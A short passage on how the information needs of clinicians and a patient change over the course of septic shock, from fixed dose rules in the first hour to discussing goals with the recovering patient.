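These needs can change during a single illness. In the first hour of septic shock, a nurse needs clear dose limits and a rule learned in advance. Two days later, the team has time on its morning round to compare ways of withdrawing treatment and discuss what would make them change the plan. Once the patient is well enough to talk, the doctor can explain her remaining choices and ask which outcomes matter most to her.
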